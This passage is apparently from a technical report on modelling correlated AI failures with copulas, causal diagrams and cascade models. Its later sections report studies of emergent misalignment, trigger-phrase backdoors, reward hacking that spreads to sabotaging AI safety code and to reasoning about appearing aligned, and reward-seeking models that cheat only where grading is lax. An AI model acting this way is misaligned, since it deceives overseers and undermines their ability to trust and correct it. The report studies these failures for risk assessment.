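The compression distance between two texts is small when they share patterns, because the compression program then needs little extra space for the second text. Tieman and Markou also calculated the distance after shuffling the characters in each response, which changes their order but keeps the same length and mix of characters. They kept only the part of the original distance that the shuffled distance did not predict.

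Pairs of models that were further apart by this measure shared fewer wrong answers on all ten quiz benchmarks, after adjusting for accuracy and for similarity in meaning. The average rank correlation was modest (–0.22), corresponding to about 5% of the variation between pairs. How much the responses differed in meaning barely predicted shared wrong answers on its own.

Even a weak predictor can help when there are many groups to choose from. Tieman and Markou scored all 501,942 possible groups of five models and compared the 200 most diverse with other groups of similar accuracy. By majority vote, the diverse groups gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for the other groups, and 72.4 correct answers, compared with 71.6. When four of the five models had to agree, the diverse groups answered fewer questions and were no more reliable on those they answered. All of these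 benchmarks have short answers that a program can check. It is unknown whether the method also works for agents or for harmful behaviour.

Some shared errors will remain whichever models a company chooses. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) shows mathematically why training several models on the same data sometimes helps and sometimes does not. If a model misjudges a case because of random choices made during training, a model from another training run may get it right. But if the data contain no example of a rare kind of fault, every model trained on them may miss it. When the fault occurs in a proportion *p* of cases, the probability that *n* training examples contain no instance of it is (1 – *p*)ⁿ. For a fault that occurs once in 10,000 cases, that probability is 37% with 10,000 examples and 5% with 30,000.

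Models from different companies can share such a gap because they learn from much of the same public code. Ghanem therefore recommends adding tools that do not learn from examples, such as a program that checks code against fixed rules. Such a program can catch a fault that no model has seen in training, if someone has written a rule for it.

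## Fitting a copula to severe failures

Counting joint misses shows how often two safeguards fail together, but it gives a $100 failure the same weight as a $10 million one. To estimate the worst harms, an assessor needs to know how often two losses are severe at the same time, and such cases are usually too rare to estimate reliably by counting.

A copula lets the assessor learn from milder cases as well as severe ones. It describes how two quantities rise and fall together over their whole range, so the assessor can extend the pattern to combinations too rare to observe. Climate researchers routinely use copulas, as in the work on hot and dry summers, and Touzet and colleagues review them among other techniques for AI risk. However, the assessor has to choose a formula for the extension, and different formulas can give very different estimates for the extremes.

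### Ranks and Sklar's theorem

Suppose a company runs a chatbot and a coding assistant, and records how long each was unavailable on four days.

| Day | Chatbot (minutes) | Coding assistant (minutes) | Chatbot (rank) | Coding assistant (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 10 | 25 | 1 | 2 |
| Tuesday | 20 | 15 | 2 | 1 |
| Wednesday | 45 | 600 | 3 | 4 |
| Thursday | 300 | 90 | 4 | 3 |

The ranks keep the order of the outages and discard their length. Kendall's rank correlation, τ, measures how well the two orders agree. Four days form six pairs. In four pairs, the day with the longer chatbot outage also had the longer coding outage, and in the other two it had the shorter one, so τ is (4 – 2)/6, or one third. It would be 1 if the orders agreed completely, and would average zero if the lengths of the two kinds of outage were independent.

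To prepare the data for a copula, the assessor divides each rank by five, which is one more than the number of observations. Wednesday's ranks become (0.6, 0.8). The values of each quantity are now evenly spaced between 0 and 1, whether the company measured it in minutes, dollars or users, and the only information left is how the two quantities vary together.

The mathematician Abe Sklar proved in 1959 that this separation always works. Let F₁(*x*) be the probability that the chatbot is down for at most *x* minutes, and F₂(*y*) the same for the coding assistant. Sklar's theorem states that for any joint distribution F there is a copula C such that

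F(*x*, *y*) = C(F₁(*x*), F₂(*y*)).

If both quantities vary continuously, there is only one such copula. Conversely, any copula and any two marginal distributions combine into a valid joint distribution. An assessor can therefore model the severity of each failure first and the dependence between them afterwards. If a better backup system halves the length of every chatbot outage, F₁ changes but the copula stays the same, because the outages keep the same ranking by length.

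If *u* and *v* are the probabilities that each quantity stays below its threshold, the probability that both exceed their thresholds is

1 – *u* – *v* + C(*u*, *v*).

C(*u*, *v*) is *uv* if the two quantities are independent, and the smaller of *u* and *v* if they always rise and fall together. Copula families describe the degrees of dependence between these two cases.

### Four families and their tails

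A Gaussian copula has the dependence of two normally distributed quantities with correlation ρ. Its formula is

C(*u*, *v*) = Φρ(Φ⁻¹(*u*), Φ⁻¹(*v*)),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a value on the normal curve and Φρ is the joint normal distribution. The quantities themselves don't have to be normal. Outage lengths can have any distribution and still have a Gaussian copula.

A t copula starts from the same two normal quantities but multiplies both by one random factor. Occasionally this factor is very large, and both quantities become extreme together. This happens more often with fewer degrees of freedom. With four degrees of freedom, extremes coincide more often than they would under independence, even if ρ is zero.

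The Gumbel copula is

C(*u*, *v*) = exp(–[(–ln *u*)^θ + (–ln *v*)^θ]^(1/θ)),

where θ = 1 means independence and larger values mean stronger dependence. High values coincide especially often. The Clayton copula,

C(*u*, *v*) = (*u*^–θ + *v*^–θ – 1)^(–1/θ),

has the opposite shape, with especially frequent joint low values. It suits measures for which low is bad, such as the share of a day that a service was available. For losses, modellers turn it around and call the result a survival Clayton copula, as in the simulations of data breaches in *Parametric insurance for extreme risks* (2023).

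The families differ most in tail dependence. This is the probability that one quantity is extreme given that the other is, in the limit of ever rarer extremes:

λ = lim P(V > *q* given U > *q*) as *q* approaches 1,

where U and V are the two quantities on the scale from 0 to 1. If λ is 0.5, half of the most extreme values of one quantity coincide with equally extreme values of the other, however rare the extremes. If λ is zero, joint extremes become an ever smaller share of all extremes.

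An assessor cannot work out λ from the rank correlation τ alone. In the table, τ is one third for all four copula families, as in the outage data. The table gives the probability that both losses exceed a threshold that each exceeds once in 10, 100 or 1,000 cases.

| Copula | Parameter | Tail dependence | Both one-in-10 | Both one-in-100 | Both one-in-1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence (τ = 0) | none | 0 | 1% | 0.01% | 0.0001% |
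| Gaussian | ρ = 0.5 | 0 | 3.2% | 0.13% | 0.005% |
| t, four degrees of freedom | ρ = 0.5 | 0.25 | 3.8% | 0.29% | 0.026% |
| Gumbel | θ = 1.5 | 0.41 | 4.6% | 0.42% | 0.041% |
| Survival Clayton | θ = 1 | 0.50 | 5.3% | 0.50% | 0.050% |

The highest estimate among the four families is 1.6 times the lowest for one-in-10 losses, about four times for one-in-100 losses, and about nine times for one-in-1,000 losses. In a system that handles a thousand cases a day, two one-in-1,000 failures would coincide every 18 days with the Gaussian copula and every two days with the survival Clayton.

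The Gaussian copula has zero tail dependence, but it doesn't treat severe losses as independent: two one-in-100 losses coincide 13 times as often as they would by chance. The copula understates the risk only if the real losses have a heavier joint tail, as happened with the credit models that failed in 2008.

An assessor can't easily use data from the middle of the distribution to tell which copula family is right. In 200 records, the assessor would expect about 6 cases in the worst tenth on both measures if the copula were Gaussian, 9 if Gumbel and 11 if survival Clayton. Chance alone can shift these counts by two or three in either direction.

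### How climate researchers fit a copula

September and October 2023 were both exceptionally warm in Vienna. In *Climate change contribution to the 2023 autumn temperature records in Vienna*, Laimighofer and Formayer (2024) used temperatures going back to 1775 to estimate how rarely two such months follow each other.

They first subtracted a smooth trend from each month's temperatures, since the later years were warmer, and checked that no trend remained. An AI assessor would have to do the same if, for example, a service had gained users, so that each outage affected more people than the last.

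They then fitted a normal distribution to each month. Relative to the climate of its time, September 2023 had a return period of 53 years and October 2023 had one of 30 years. The normal distribution looks reasonable for the extremes. A 249-year record should contain about two or three Septembers with return periods above 100 years, and as many Octobers. They found two such Septembers and three such Octobers.

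A statistical test rejected independence, although the rank correlation was only 0.11. Laimighofer and Formayer chose the Gumbel copula family because it emphasises joint high values. They estimated its parameter θ by maximum likelihood, which finds the value that makes the observed pairs most probable, and repeated the estimate on 1,000 random resamples of the data to measure its uncertainty.

Putting the return periods and θ into the formula for joint exceedance gave a joint return period of 324 years. Under independence it would be 53 × 30, or 1,590 years. The 90% confidence interval runs from 176 to 1,562 years, so even two and a half centuries of data barely distinguish the estimate from the value under independence.

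The main text does not compare the Gumbel copula with other families, though the choice of family matters. If θ is set to match the rank correlation of 0.11, the Gumbel copula gives about 240 years, while a Gaussian copula with the same rank correlation gives about 700. A standard check is to simulate many data sets of the same size from the fitted copula and see whether the real data lie unusually far from the copula compared with the simulated data. Because the correlation is so weak, both families might well pass this check.

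*Future changes in the risk of compound hot and dry events* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2022) names four candidate copula families for heat and drought in China and uses the Gaussian one without giving a reason. *Hotspot movement of compound events on the Europe continent* (Doshi, Lohmann and Ionita, 2023) examines pairs and triples of climate measures and selects the best-fitting family separately for each square of the map. This allows for regional differences, but the best fit may change from one square to the next partly by chance.

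Hu and O'Hagan (2021) point out in *Copula Averaging for Tail Dependence in Insurance Claims Data* that several copulas often fit the same insurance claims well but imply different tail dependence. They therefore average the results instead of choosing one copula, giving more weight to the models that the data support better. An average is convenient when an insurer needs one number, but the separate results are more useful for a safety decision because they show whether the decision would change with the choice of copula family.

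Another approach is to estimate tail dependence directly from the most extreme observations. Ganguli and Merz (2019), in *Extreme Coastal Water Levels Exacerbate Fluvial Flood Hazards in Northwestern Europe*, did this for 520 pairs of tide gauges and river gauges. The overall correlation was statistically significant for 20% of pairs, but tail dependence was significant for 36% or 60%, depending on the estimator. For the River Ribble in England, τ was 0.16, which was not significant, while the two estimates of tail dependence were 0.28 and 0.44. In their copula model, the river's 50-year flood rose from 545 to 670 cubic metres per second when the coastal water level was in its highest tenth.

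The river study is a good reason not to dismiss a weak correlation, but its tail estimates are less certain than they look. Each pair of gauges had at most 45 years of data, so the worst tenth contained only four or five years. The estimator that gave 0.28 also assumes a form of dependence typical of extremes, so it can give a positive value for data from a Gaussian copula, whose true tail dependence is zero. An AI assessor with a few dozen serious incidents would face the same problem.

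### More than two losses

Gaussian and t copulas extend easily to many variables, with a separate correlation for each pair, but the t copula has a single degrees-of-freedom parameter for all pairs. The simple versions of the Gumbel and Clayton copulas are even more restrictive because they give every pair the same dependence. That would poorly describe a company whose chatbot and coding assistant share a model provider while its payment system runs elsewhere.

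Vine copulas remove this restriction by building a joint distribution from two-variable copulas. For three losses, the assessor might choose one copula for the chatbot and the provider, another for the provider and the coding assistant, and a third for the chatbot and the coding assistant given the state of the provider. Each can come from a different family. If the losses of the two products are related only through the provider, the third is the independence copula.

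A vine for *n* variables contains *n*(*n* – 1)/2 pair copulas, so ten variables need 45. Most of these describe the dependence between two variables after allowing for several others. Modellers often assume independence at the higher levels so that the model needs less data. An assessor who does this should have a reason to believe this further assumption, since readers may overlook it.

### Which AI data suit a copula

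Copulas work best with quantities that take many values, such as financial loss, hours of downtime or the number of users affected. Days without an outage complicate the fit because they all have zero downtime and so tie for the lowest rank. One solution is to count how often two services fail, alone and together, and to fit a copula only to outage severity on days when both failed.

Pass/fail data don't determine a unique copula. In the earlier example, two AI reviewers each miss 10% of faults, and both miss the same 4% of faults. Each reviewer's cumulative distribution takes only one value between 0 and 1, which is 0.9. The data therefore fix the copula only at the point (0.9, 0.9), where it must equal 0.84, the share of faults that both reviewers find. Every copula that passes through this point fits the data perfectly.

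Suppose the company now wants to know how often both reviewers' misses are among their own most serious 1%. A Gaussian copula through the known point gives 0.20%, and a Gumbel copula gives 0.35%. Other copulas through the same point give anything from 0% to 1%. The differences come entirely from the assumed copula family, because a pass/fail record contains no information about severity.

The parameter of a Gaussian copula fitted to such data is the tetrachoric correlation, which is the correlation between the hidden normal variables behind the misses. The ordinary correlation between the reviewers' misses was 0.33, but the parameter has to be about 0.61 to reproduce a joint miss rate of 4%. An assessor who entered 0.33 would predict a joint miss rate of only 2.3%.

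In *A Framework to Quantify the Probability of Future Cyber Loss Events*, Peters and Eian (2026) predicted which of 110,924 ordinary computers at 23 organisations would be involved in a security incident in the following week. The predictions for single computers were good, and they describe how copulas could combine them into a risk for a whole organisation. But they note that the copula is generally not unique for pass/fail data, and they leave modelling the dependence between computers to future work.

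Their example shows how much that missing step matters. A business process needs four machines and has two backups, so it stops if more than two of the six fail. On average, a machine was in an incident in 0.134% of weeks. If incidents were independent and each one disabled a machine, three or more would fail in the same week about once in 400,000 years. If just 1% of each machine's incidents disabled all six, the process would stop about once in 1,400 years.

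### Perrier's delivery business

*Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) applies copulas to a hypothetical delivery business. Each day the business forecasts demand, picks goods in a warehouse and delivers them. The paper compares three versions of the business: without AI, with AI only in the warehouse, and with AI at all three stages.

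Perrier had no records of AI failures to fit, so he used what he calls lookalike distributions. These have the shape of a familiar process, such as conventional warehouse automation, with a small added probability of an extreme failure. For example, picking takes 10 units of time on average without AI. With AI it usually takes 8, but there is a 2% chance of a failure that could cause a very long delay. A company could later replace these distributions with real data.

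Perrier linked the three stages with a Gaussian copula and ran simulations to get a distribution of the total. He also built a Markov chain model, in which each stage is working, has a minor failure or has a major failure, and the current state determines the probabilities of the next. In that model, AI makes minor failures less likely but opens a new route to a major one. He reports two measures of severe outcomes. The 95% value at risk is the total that the business stays below in 95% of runs, and the expected shortfall is the average total in the worst 5%.

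| Model | Use of AI | Mean | Chance of exceeding the limit | 95% value at risk | Expected shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copula (limit 30) | None | 12.97 | 17% | 42.84 | 50.45 |
| Copula (limit 30) | Warehouse only | 10.86 | 11% | 37.78 | 44.82 |
| Copula (limit 30) | All stages | 11.83 | 5% | 30.58 | 63.09 |
| Markov chain (limit 100) | None | 39.57 | 4% | 91.44 | 129.83 |
| Markov chain (limit 100) | Warehouse only | 40.36 | 6% | 127.64 | 165.64 |
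| Markov chain (limit 100) | All stages | 43.94 | 11% | 166.60 | 210.77 |

In the copula model, using AI at every stage lowers the value at risk by 29% but raises the expected shortfall by 25%. Both can happen because the value at risk doesn't measure how bad the worst 5% of days are. If AI improves most days and makes a few much worse, a manager who looks only at the value at risk will see an improvement. This warning doesn't depend on the exact numbers.

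Perrier assumed the inputs, so the results provide little evidence about AI. AI in the warehouse lowers the expected shortfall in the copula model but raises it in the Markov chain. Perrier concludes that AI typically lowers the average outcome but makes the tail heavier. However, the average rises with AI in the Markov chain, and the tail becomes lighter in the copula model when only the warehouse uses AI.

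The total in the copula model is also hard to interpret. Perrier adds forecast error, a percentage that can be positive or negative, to picking and delivery times, so a forecast that is 30% too low appears to speed up the business. The mean without AI, 12.97, is close to 10 for picking plus about 3 for delivery because positive and negative forecast errors cancel out. Perrier also uses the copula to link forecast error to picking time, because both too much and too little stock can slow the work. But a positive correlation makes picking slow for errors in one direction and fast for errors in the other. Using the absolute value of the error would have solved both problems.

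The AI forecaster also lacks the extreme errors that Perrier describes. Its ordinary errors have a standard deviation of 10 and an average size of about 8, ignoring sign. In about 2% of cases, the error comes instead from a distribution meant to represent rare, large mistakes, but the mean of that distribution is only 3.74. The errors meant to be large are therefore typically less than half the size of the ordinary ones.

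The higher expected shortfall must therefore have another source. Picking failures alone are unlikely to explain it, because the version with AI only in the warehouse has them too and its expected shortfall falls. The remaining explanations are delivery failures, or a few very large picking delays that happened to occur in one simulation and not the other. Perrier doesn't state the parameters of either tail or the correlations between the stages, so readers can't check which explanation is right.

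Perrier reports no run with the dependence removed, which is the most important omission for the study of joint risk. The published distributions give enough detail to approximate such a run for the business without AI. If the three stages were independent, the value at risk would be about 39 and the expected shortfall about 46, compared with 42.84 and 50.45 in the copula model. Dependence therefore adds only about 10% to each measure. Forecast error alone accounts for about 90% of the variance under independence, so reducing its standard deviation from 15 to 10 also explains much of the fall in the value at risk with AI.

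A Gaussian copula was also a weak choice for a study of catastrophic AI failures, because it has no tail dependence. If one flawed model ran all three stages, severe failures might coincide far more often than the copula implies. Repeating the simulation with a t or survival Clayton copula at the same rank correlation would have shown how much the choice of copula affected the results.

An appendix proposes filling gaps in the data by asking a language model for imaginary observations. The sample prompt describes an AI forecaster that is usually accurate "but occasionally produces large outliers". The model will presumably include some outliers in response, so a distribution fitted to its answers would reproduce the prompt's assumption as if it were evidence.

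### Copulas fitted to real records

Since Perrier's study, researchers have fitted copulas to the recorded mistakes of language models. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, used a Gaussian copula to explain why adding more models to a group eventually stops helping. If every model has accuracy α and every pair has the same hidden correlation ρ, the error rate of even an unlimited number of models cannot fall below

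Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 – α) / √ρ).

This floor is about 12% when accuracy is 80% and the correlation is 0.5. They tested the approach on medical questions, general-knowledge questions and film reviews, all with two possible answers, and report that the Gaussian copula captures real models' errors well.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that copulas underestimated how often models fail together when many models answered open-ended questions. Chen gave 67 models the same 330 mathematics problems, and every model was wrong on 17 of them (5.2%). A Gaussian copula with a separate correlation for each pair of models predicted 2.3%. A Clayton copula, which has tail dependence, predicted 2.6%, so switching to a family with a heavier tail did not correct the underestimate.

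Chen, like most modellers, fitted the copulas to pairs of models, but pairs don't determine how often larger groups fail together. Suppose three safeguards each fail in 10% of cases and each pair fails together in 4%. The probability that all three fail together can still be anything from 0% to 4%. A Gaussian copula fitted to the pairs gives about 2.3%, but that figure comes from the formula, not the data. When Chen drew random groups from the 67 models, the prediction was accurate for pairs and became steadily worse as the groups grew.

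Chen's explanation is that a small share of problems defeats every model at once. If that share is π, and each of *m* models otherwise fails independently with probability *a*, they all fail with probability

π + (1 – π)*a*ᵐ.

The probability that all models fail never drops below π, however many models there are, just as shared failures set a minimum probability that all backup generators fail in the beta factor model. In a Gaussian copula with correlations below 1, the probability that all models fail keeps falling towards zero as models are added. A wrong answer key would produce the same pattern as a problem that is too hard for every model, so it is worth reading the problems that all models failed before fitting anything to them.

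Question format may explain much of the disagreement between the two studies. In Chen's comparison, none of 79 difficult science questions was missed by every model in multiple-choice form, but all the models failed the same 10 when they had to write their own answers. A model can guess right when there are only a few options, and Turkmen and colleagues used questions with just two. Many safety failures are closer to open-ended answers, so Chen's result is more relevant to them, although it rests on 17 problems and doesn't measure severity.

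Chen also shows that using the wrong kind of correlation can greatly underestimate how often models fail together. With the tetrachoric correlation, a simplified Gaussian copula predicted that all 67 models would fail on 2.1% of the mathematics problems. With the ordinary correlation of passes and failures, it predicted 0.16%, about one thirtieth of the true rate. An earlier version of Chen's analysis contained this mistake.

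Researchers have longer records for losses from cyberattacks, which are closer to what an insurer or a safety assessor wants to measure. *Simulation Methods for Robust Risk Assessment and the Distorted Mix Approach* (2020) models five types of data breach. It adds up the records exposed by each type over two-month periods and joins the types with a copula. Breaches vary enormously in size. In the distribution fitted to one type, the median is about 19,000 exposed records and the mean about 370,000. With marginal distributions this skewed, a few incidents can dominate the total whichever copula is used.

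Adding up losses over fixed periods also leaves few observations. *Cyber Loss Model Risk Translates to Premium Mispricing and Risk Sensitivity* (2022) compares quarterly losses between American industries from 1990 to 2020, with about 123 data points for each industry. Only six are in the worst 5%, so an estimate of tail dependence relies mainly on how many of those six coincide with another industry's worst quarters.

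Real losses don't always have a heavy joint tail. In *Forecast Relative Error Decomposition* (2024), counts of breaches by hackers and by insiders show signs of independence in the upper tail. This is plausible because a hacking campaign gives employees no particular reason to steal data, but the many periods with zero breaches make the pattern harder to interpret. An assessor who chose a survival Clayton copula for such data to be cautious would overstate the joint risk.

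Nobody seems to have fitted a copula to recorded financial losses from AI failures yet. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (2026), which treats usage-capped AI subscriptions as a form of insurance, explains that AI catastrophes have been too rare to estimate tail dependence directly, so modellers have to borrow it from cloud outages, attacks through widely used software, or faulty updates to earlier models. Each resembles only part of the problem. For example, records of cloud outages could show how often many customers lose service at once, but a flawed model update can make answers worse while every service keeps running.

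## Separating shared causes from chains of failure

A copula describes how strongly two losses are linked, but not why, and the remedy depends on the reason. If two failures share a common cause, preventing one leaves the other as likely as before, whereas in a cascade, preventing the first failure also prevents those it would have caused.

Suppose a company runs its AI agents in pairs. The second agent starts after the first has finished and can read the first agent's files. In 5,000 pairs, the first agent cheats 600 times and the second 650 times. The second agent cheats in 47% of the pairs where the first did, but in only 8% of the others. The second agent may be imitating the first, in which case the company might block access to the files. But some of the tasks are impossible to complete honestly because of design mistakes, and both agents might cheat on those without any contact.

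### Drawing the causal diagram

A causal diagram has a node for each condition or failure and an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. Three nodes can form a fork, a chain or a collider.

| Diagram | Example | Are A and B dependent? | Are they dependent when C is held fixed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fork: A ← C → B | An impossible task leads both agents to cheat | Yes | No |
| Chain: A → C → B | The first agent's cheat leaves a trick in the folder, and the second agent uses it | Yes | No |
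| Collider: A → C ← B | Either of two failures puts a case in an incident database | No | Yes |

A collider explains why two unrelated failures can seem to exclude each other in a database that lists only failures. The fork and the chain produce the same pattern of dependence in the records of A, B and C, so an assessor needs outside knowledge, such as the order of events, to tell them apart. A shared cause such as an impossible task is present before either agent starts, whereas a trick that links two failures in a chain appears in the folder only after the first agent has cheated.

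The word "cascade" is often used for both shared causes and chains of failure. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) discusses as cascading effects minor defects in a foundation model that spread to every product built on it. Strictly, such a defect is a shared cause, because each product fails from the defect itself and not from another product's failure. Withdrawing one product therefore does nothing to protect the rest.

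### Conditioning on the shared cause

The company can look for imitation by separating the impossible tasks from the solvable ones.

| Tasks | Pairs | First agent cheats | Second cheats after the first has | Second cheats otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible | 1,000 | 400 | 240 of 400 (60%) | 180 of 600 (30%) |
| Solvable | 4,000 | 200 | 40 of 200 (20%) | 190 of 3,800 (5%) |

Within each group, the second agent still cheats more often after the first has cheated, so the impossible tasks don't fully explain the pattern. To measure the remaining effect, the company averages the rates over its mix of tasks. If the first agent always cheated, the second would cheat in 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 20%, or 28%, of pairs. If the first never cheated, the second would cheat in 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5%, or 10%. The ratio of these rates is 2.8, half the 5.6 in the raw records.

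The share of B's failures that A causes is the attributable fraction,

1 – P(B if A never happens) / P(B).

Here it is 1 – 10% / 13%, or 23%, which is 150 of the second agents' 650 cheats. Closing the folder would therefore reduce their cheating from 13% to about 10% of pairs. If the company instead repaired the impossible tasks, and agents then behaved as they do on the solvable ones, cheating would fall from 13% to less than 6% of pairs for the second agents and from 12% to 5% for the first. Repairing the tasks is the better remedy, although the folder looked like the problem in the raw records.

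This calculation is reliable only if the diagram is correct. If some pairs also received a prompt that encouraged cheating, the prompt would account for part of the 23%. Holding too much fixed is also a mistake, because comparing only pairs with the same tricks in the folder would remove the effect under study.

Mukherjee, Mishra and colleagues (2023), in *Interaction between dry and hot extremes at a global scale*, applied this method to droughts and heat, using daily data from 1980 to 2018. For every location on land, they estimated the fraction of extremely hot days attributable to extremely dry soil some days earlier, and the reverse. They adjusted for rain, sunlight, the dryness of the air and the rate at which water could evaporate. In the strongest hotspots, they attributed more than 15% of the extremes of one kind to the other. Adjusting for the dryness of the air may hide part of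 the effect of heat, because hot air can hold more moisture and so dries the soil faster.

### Timing and experiments

Mukherjee and colleagues also repeated the analysis for delays of one to seven days. In the hotspots, the effect of dry soil on heat was usually strongest after one day, while the effect of heat on the soil was strongest after two to seven days. This fits the physics, since sunlight heats the air above dry soil almost at once, but hot air takes days to dry out the soil around plant roots.

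Timing can rule out one failure as the cause of another. If agent B cheated before agent A did, A's cheating did not cause B's. But the order of two failures is not enough to show that the first caused the second, because a common cause can reach different places at different times. For example, a faulty update might reach European customers in the morning and American customers in the afternoon, and the failures would seem to have spread from Europe to America. Records should also state when each failure began, since a monitor may detect the later one first.

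An experiment gives the clearest answer, and it is much easier to run on AI agents than on the climate. The company could empty the folder in a random half of the pairs and compare how often the second agents cheat. If the true rates were 13% with the folder left alone and 10% with it emptied, the company would need about 1,800 pairs in each half for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Planting a cheat in every folder in one group and leaving none in the other would widen the gap to 28% versus 10%, so about 70 pairs in each group would be enough.

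Planted cheats raise the second agent's rate of cheating by 18 percentage points, while natural cheats raise it by 25. The effects differ because natural cheats occur mostly on impossible tasks, where the second agent is easier to influence. An assessor can correct for this by planting cheats across the same mix of tasks in which natural ones occur.

### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network adds probabilities to a causal diagram. Each node has a table with its probability for every combination of its direct causes, and the joint probability is the product of these entries. If T means that the task is impossible, and A and B that the first and second agents cheat, then

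P(T, A and B) = P(T) × P(A given T) × P(B given T and A).

The task is impossible and both agents cheat in 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.6, or 4.8%, of pairs. Solvable tasks add 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.2, or 0.8%, so both agents cheat in 5.6% of pairs. The same tables can be used to reason from effects to causes. If both agents cheated, the probability that the task was impossible is 4.8 / 5.6, or 86%, so a double cheat is a good reason to inspect the task.

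To predict the effect of an intervention, the assessor removes the arrows into the node being changed and sets its value. Filtering the records for that value can give a different result. In pairs where the first agent did not cheat, the second cheated 8% of the time, but if the company stopped every first agent from cheating, the second agents would cheat 10% of the time. The filtered rate is lower because records without a first cheat contain a smaller share of impossible tasks than the company will face.

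Networks also reduce the amount of data an assessor needs. A full joint distribution of ten failures has 1,023 separate probabilities, but if each failure has at most two direct causes, a network needs no more than 35. It needs fewer because it omits arrows between some failures. Each omission is an assumption of independence, so auditors should ask for the reason behind it.

The arrows in a Bayesian network cannot form a loop, so the network cannot directly show failures that feed back into each other. Kolt and colleagues mention power cuts that cause internet outages, which in turn cause more power cuts. Modellers deal with this by giving each failure a separate node for every hour or day, so that an arrow runs from one hour's power cut to the next hour's internet outage. Perrier's Markov chain of a delivery business is a simple case of this approach.

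### One cause in training, several failures in the model

The common causes considered so far lie outside the model, but training can also create one inside it. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which it answered coding requests with insecure code and did not mention the flaws. On eight selected questions unrelated to programming, the trained model gave misaligned answers, such as recommending that AI enslave humanity, about 20% of the time, while the original model practically never did.

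They also tested whether the insecure code itself was responsible. In one version of the data, the code was just as insecure, but the users asked for insecure code for a computer security class. A model trained on this version did not become broadly misaligned, so the cause seems to be what the examples imply about the character of whoever is answering. Another model learned to write insecure code only when a trigger phrase appeared, and its answers to other questions were also misaligned mainly when the phrase was present. An assessor who didn't know the trigger would have found hardly any failures, let alone a connection between them.

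In November 2025, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, reported a similar effect from reward hacking. The researchers gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks. They then trained it on real tasks from Anthropic's own training that allowed such cheating, using reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training strengthens those that score well. As the model learned to cheat, other misconduct increased at the same time. In one test, it tried to sabotage code for AI safety research in 12% of runs. In another, about half of its answers to simple questions about its goals involved reasoning about how to appear aligned.

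Ordinary safety training on conversations made this model behave well in conversations, but it remained misaligned in many tasks where it acted as an agent. It worked better to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting. The model cheated as much as before, but the spread to other misconduct fell by 75–90%. This is good evidence that whether cheating leads to sabotage depends on what the model learns cheating to mean.

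Whether this counts as a cascade or a common cause depends on when the assessment is made. During training, learning to cheat leads to a broader change in the model, which is a cascade. After release, the changed model is a common cause of its later failures, so blocking one attempt to cheat does not make the model less likely to sabotage something else. Both studies measured each kind of misconduct in a separate test, so the rates show that one model has several failure modes, but not how often they occur in the same task.

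When failures share a cause that arises in training, such as a trait of the model, the unit of observation should be a whole training run. A million conversations with one model can give precise failure rates for that model, but they count as only one observation of whether training produces the trait. Few companies train enough comparable models to estimate how likely training is to produce it.

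### Explanations and replications from 2026

Researchers still disagree about what the common cause is. In *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, Betley (2026) proposes describing models by their "cognitive patterns", internal computations that influence a model's actions and that training can strengthen or weaken. One such pattern could cause several failures that look unrelated from outside. Earlier work at OpenAI supports the general idea. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang and colleagues found that an internal pattern of activity associated with toxic characters became stronger in misaligned models. Artificially strengthening this pattern produced more misaligned answers and weakening it produced fewer, which is evidence that the pattern is a cause of misalignment rather than a symptom.

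Another possible common cause is reward-seeking, in which a model reasons about what will earn a high score and acts on that reasoning. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes this from reward hacking, which doesn't require such reasoning. A program that steers a boat in circles to collect points is reward hacking, even though it has no concept of reward. A reward-seeking model, by contrast, may decline to cheat because it expects the grader to notice. If reward-seeking is a common cause, the failures it produces will occur together where there is no strict grader and may all be absent in a well-monitored test.

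In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), van der Weij and colleagues try to explain why such traits spread. Their mathematical framework splits a change in how common a trait is into the training pressures behind it, and they tested it on several models and training methods. It predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computing power, favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. This is because a trick that works in only one of a hundred training environments can earn a reward in only about 1% of training, while a general strategy can earn one throughout.

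An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, led to the same hypothesis that enough variety in training can make reward-seeking dominant even if it is very rare at the start. The rarer it is, the more variety this takes, and the boundary is roughly a straight line on a log-log plot. If the prediction holds for real systems, a company that broadens its training to improve its models could also strengthen a common cause of their failures.

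The experimental evidence is mixed. Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of one model from different stages of training and taught each that its grader rewarded one thing while its users or developers wanted another. Later versions were more likely to do what the grader rewarded. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the test with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no such effect. The two models differ in size and training, so the failure to replicate limits how far the original finding extends but does not refute it.

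A common cause can also be beneficial. OpenAI researchers reported in 2026 that training a model on traits such as truthfulness improved its results on several alignment tests at once. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, reproduced the main results on GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI. After only 100 training steps, the model did better in subjects absent from its training, on general alignment tests, and when prompts pushed it to play a harmful character. The results were much weaker on two other models. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their training data were not good enough to improve those models, or that newer models had less room to improve. One change in training can therefore shift several failure rates together, making an assessor's earlier estimates of all of them outdated.

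### A simple model of spread

For cascades, the main question is how far one failure spreads. Epidemiologists use a simple model for this. Suppose each failure causes on average R further failures. One initial failure then causes R more, those cause R² more, and so on. If R is below 1, the expected total is

1 + R + R² + … = 1 / (1 – R).

| R | Expected total | Outbreaks that end with the first failure | Outbreaks with 100 or more failures |
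|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 61% | practically none |
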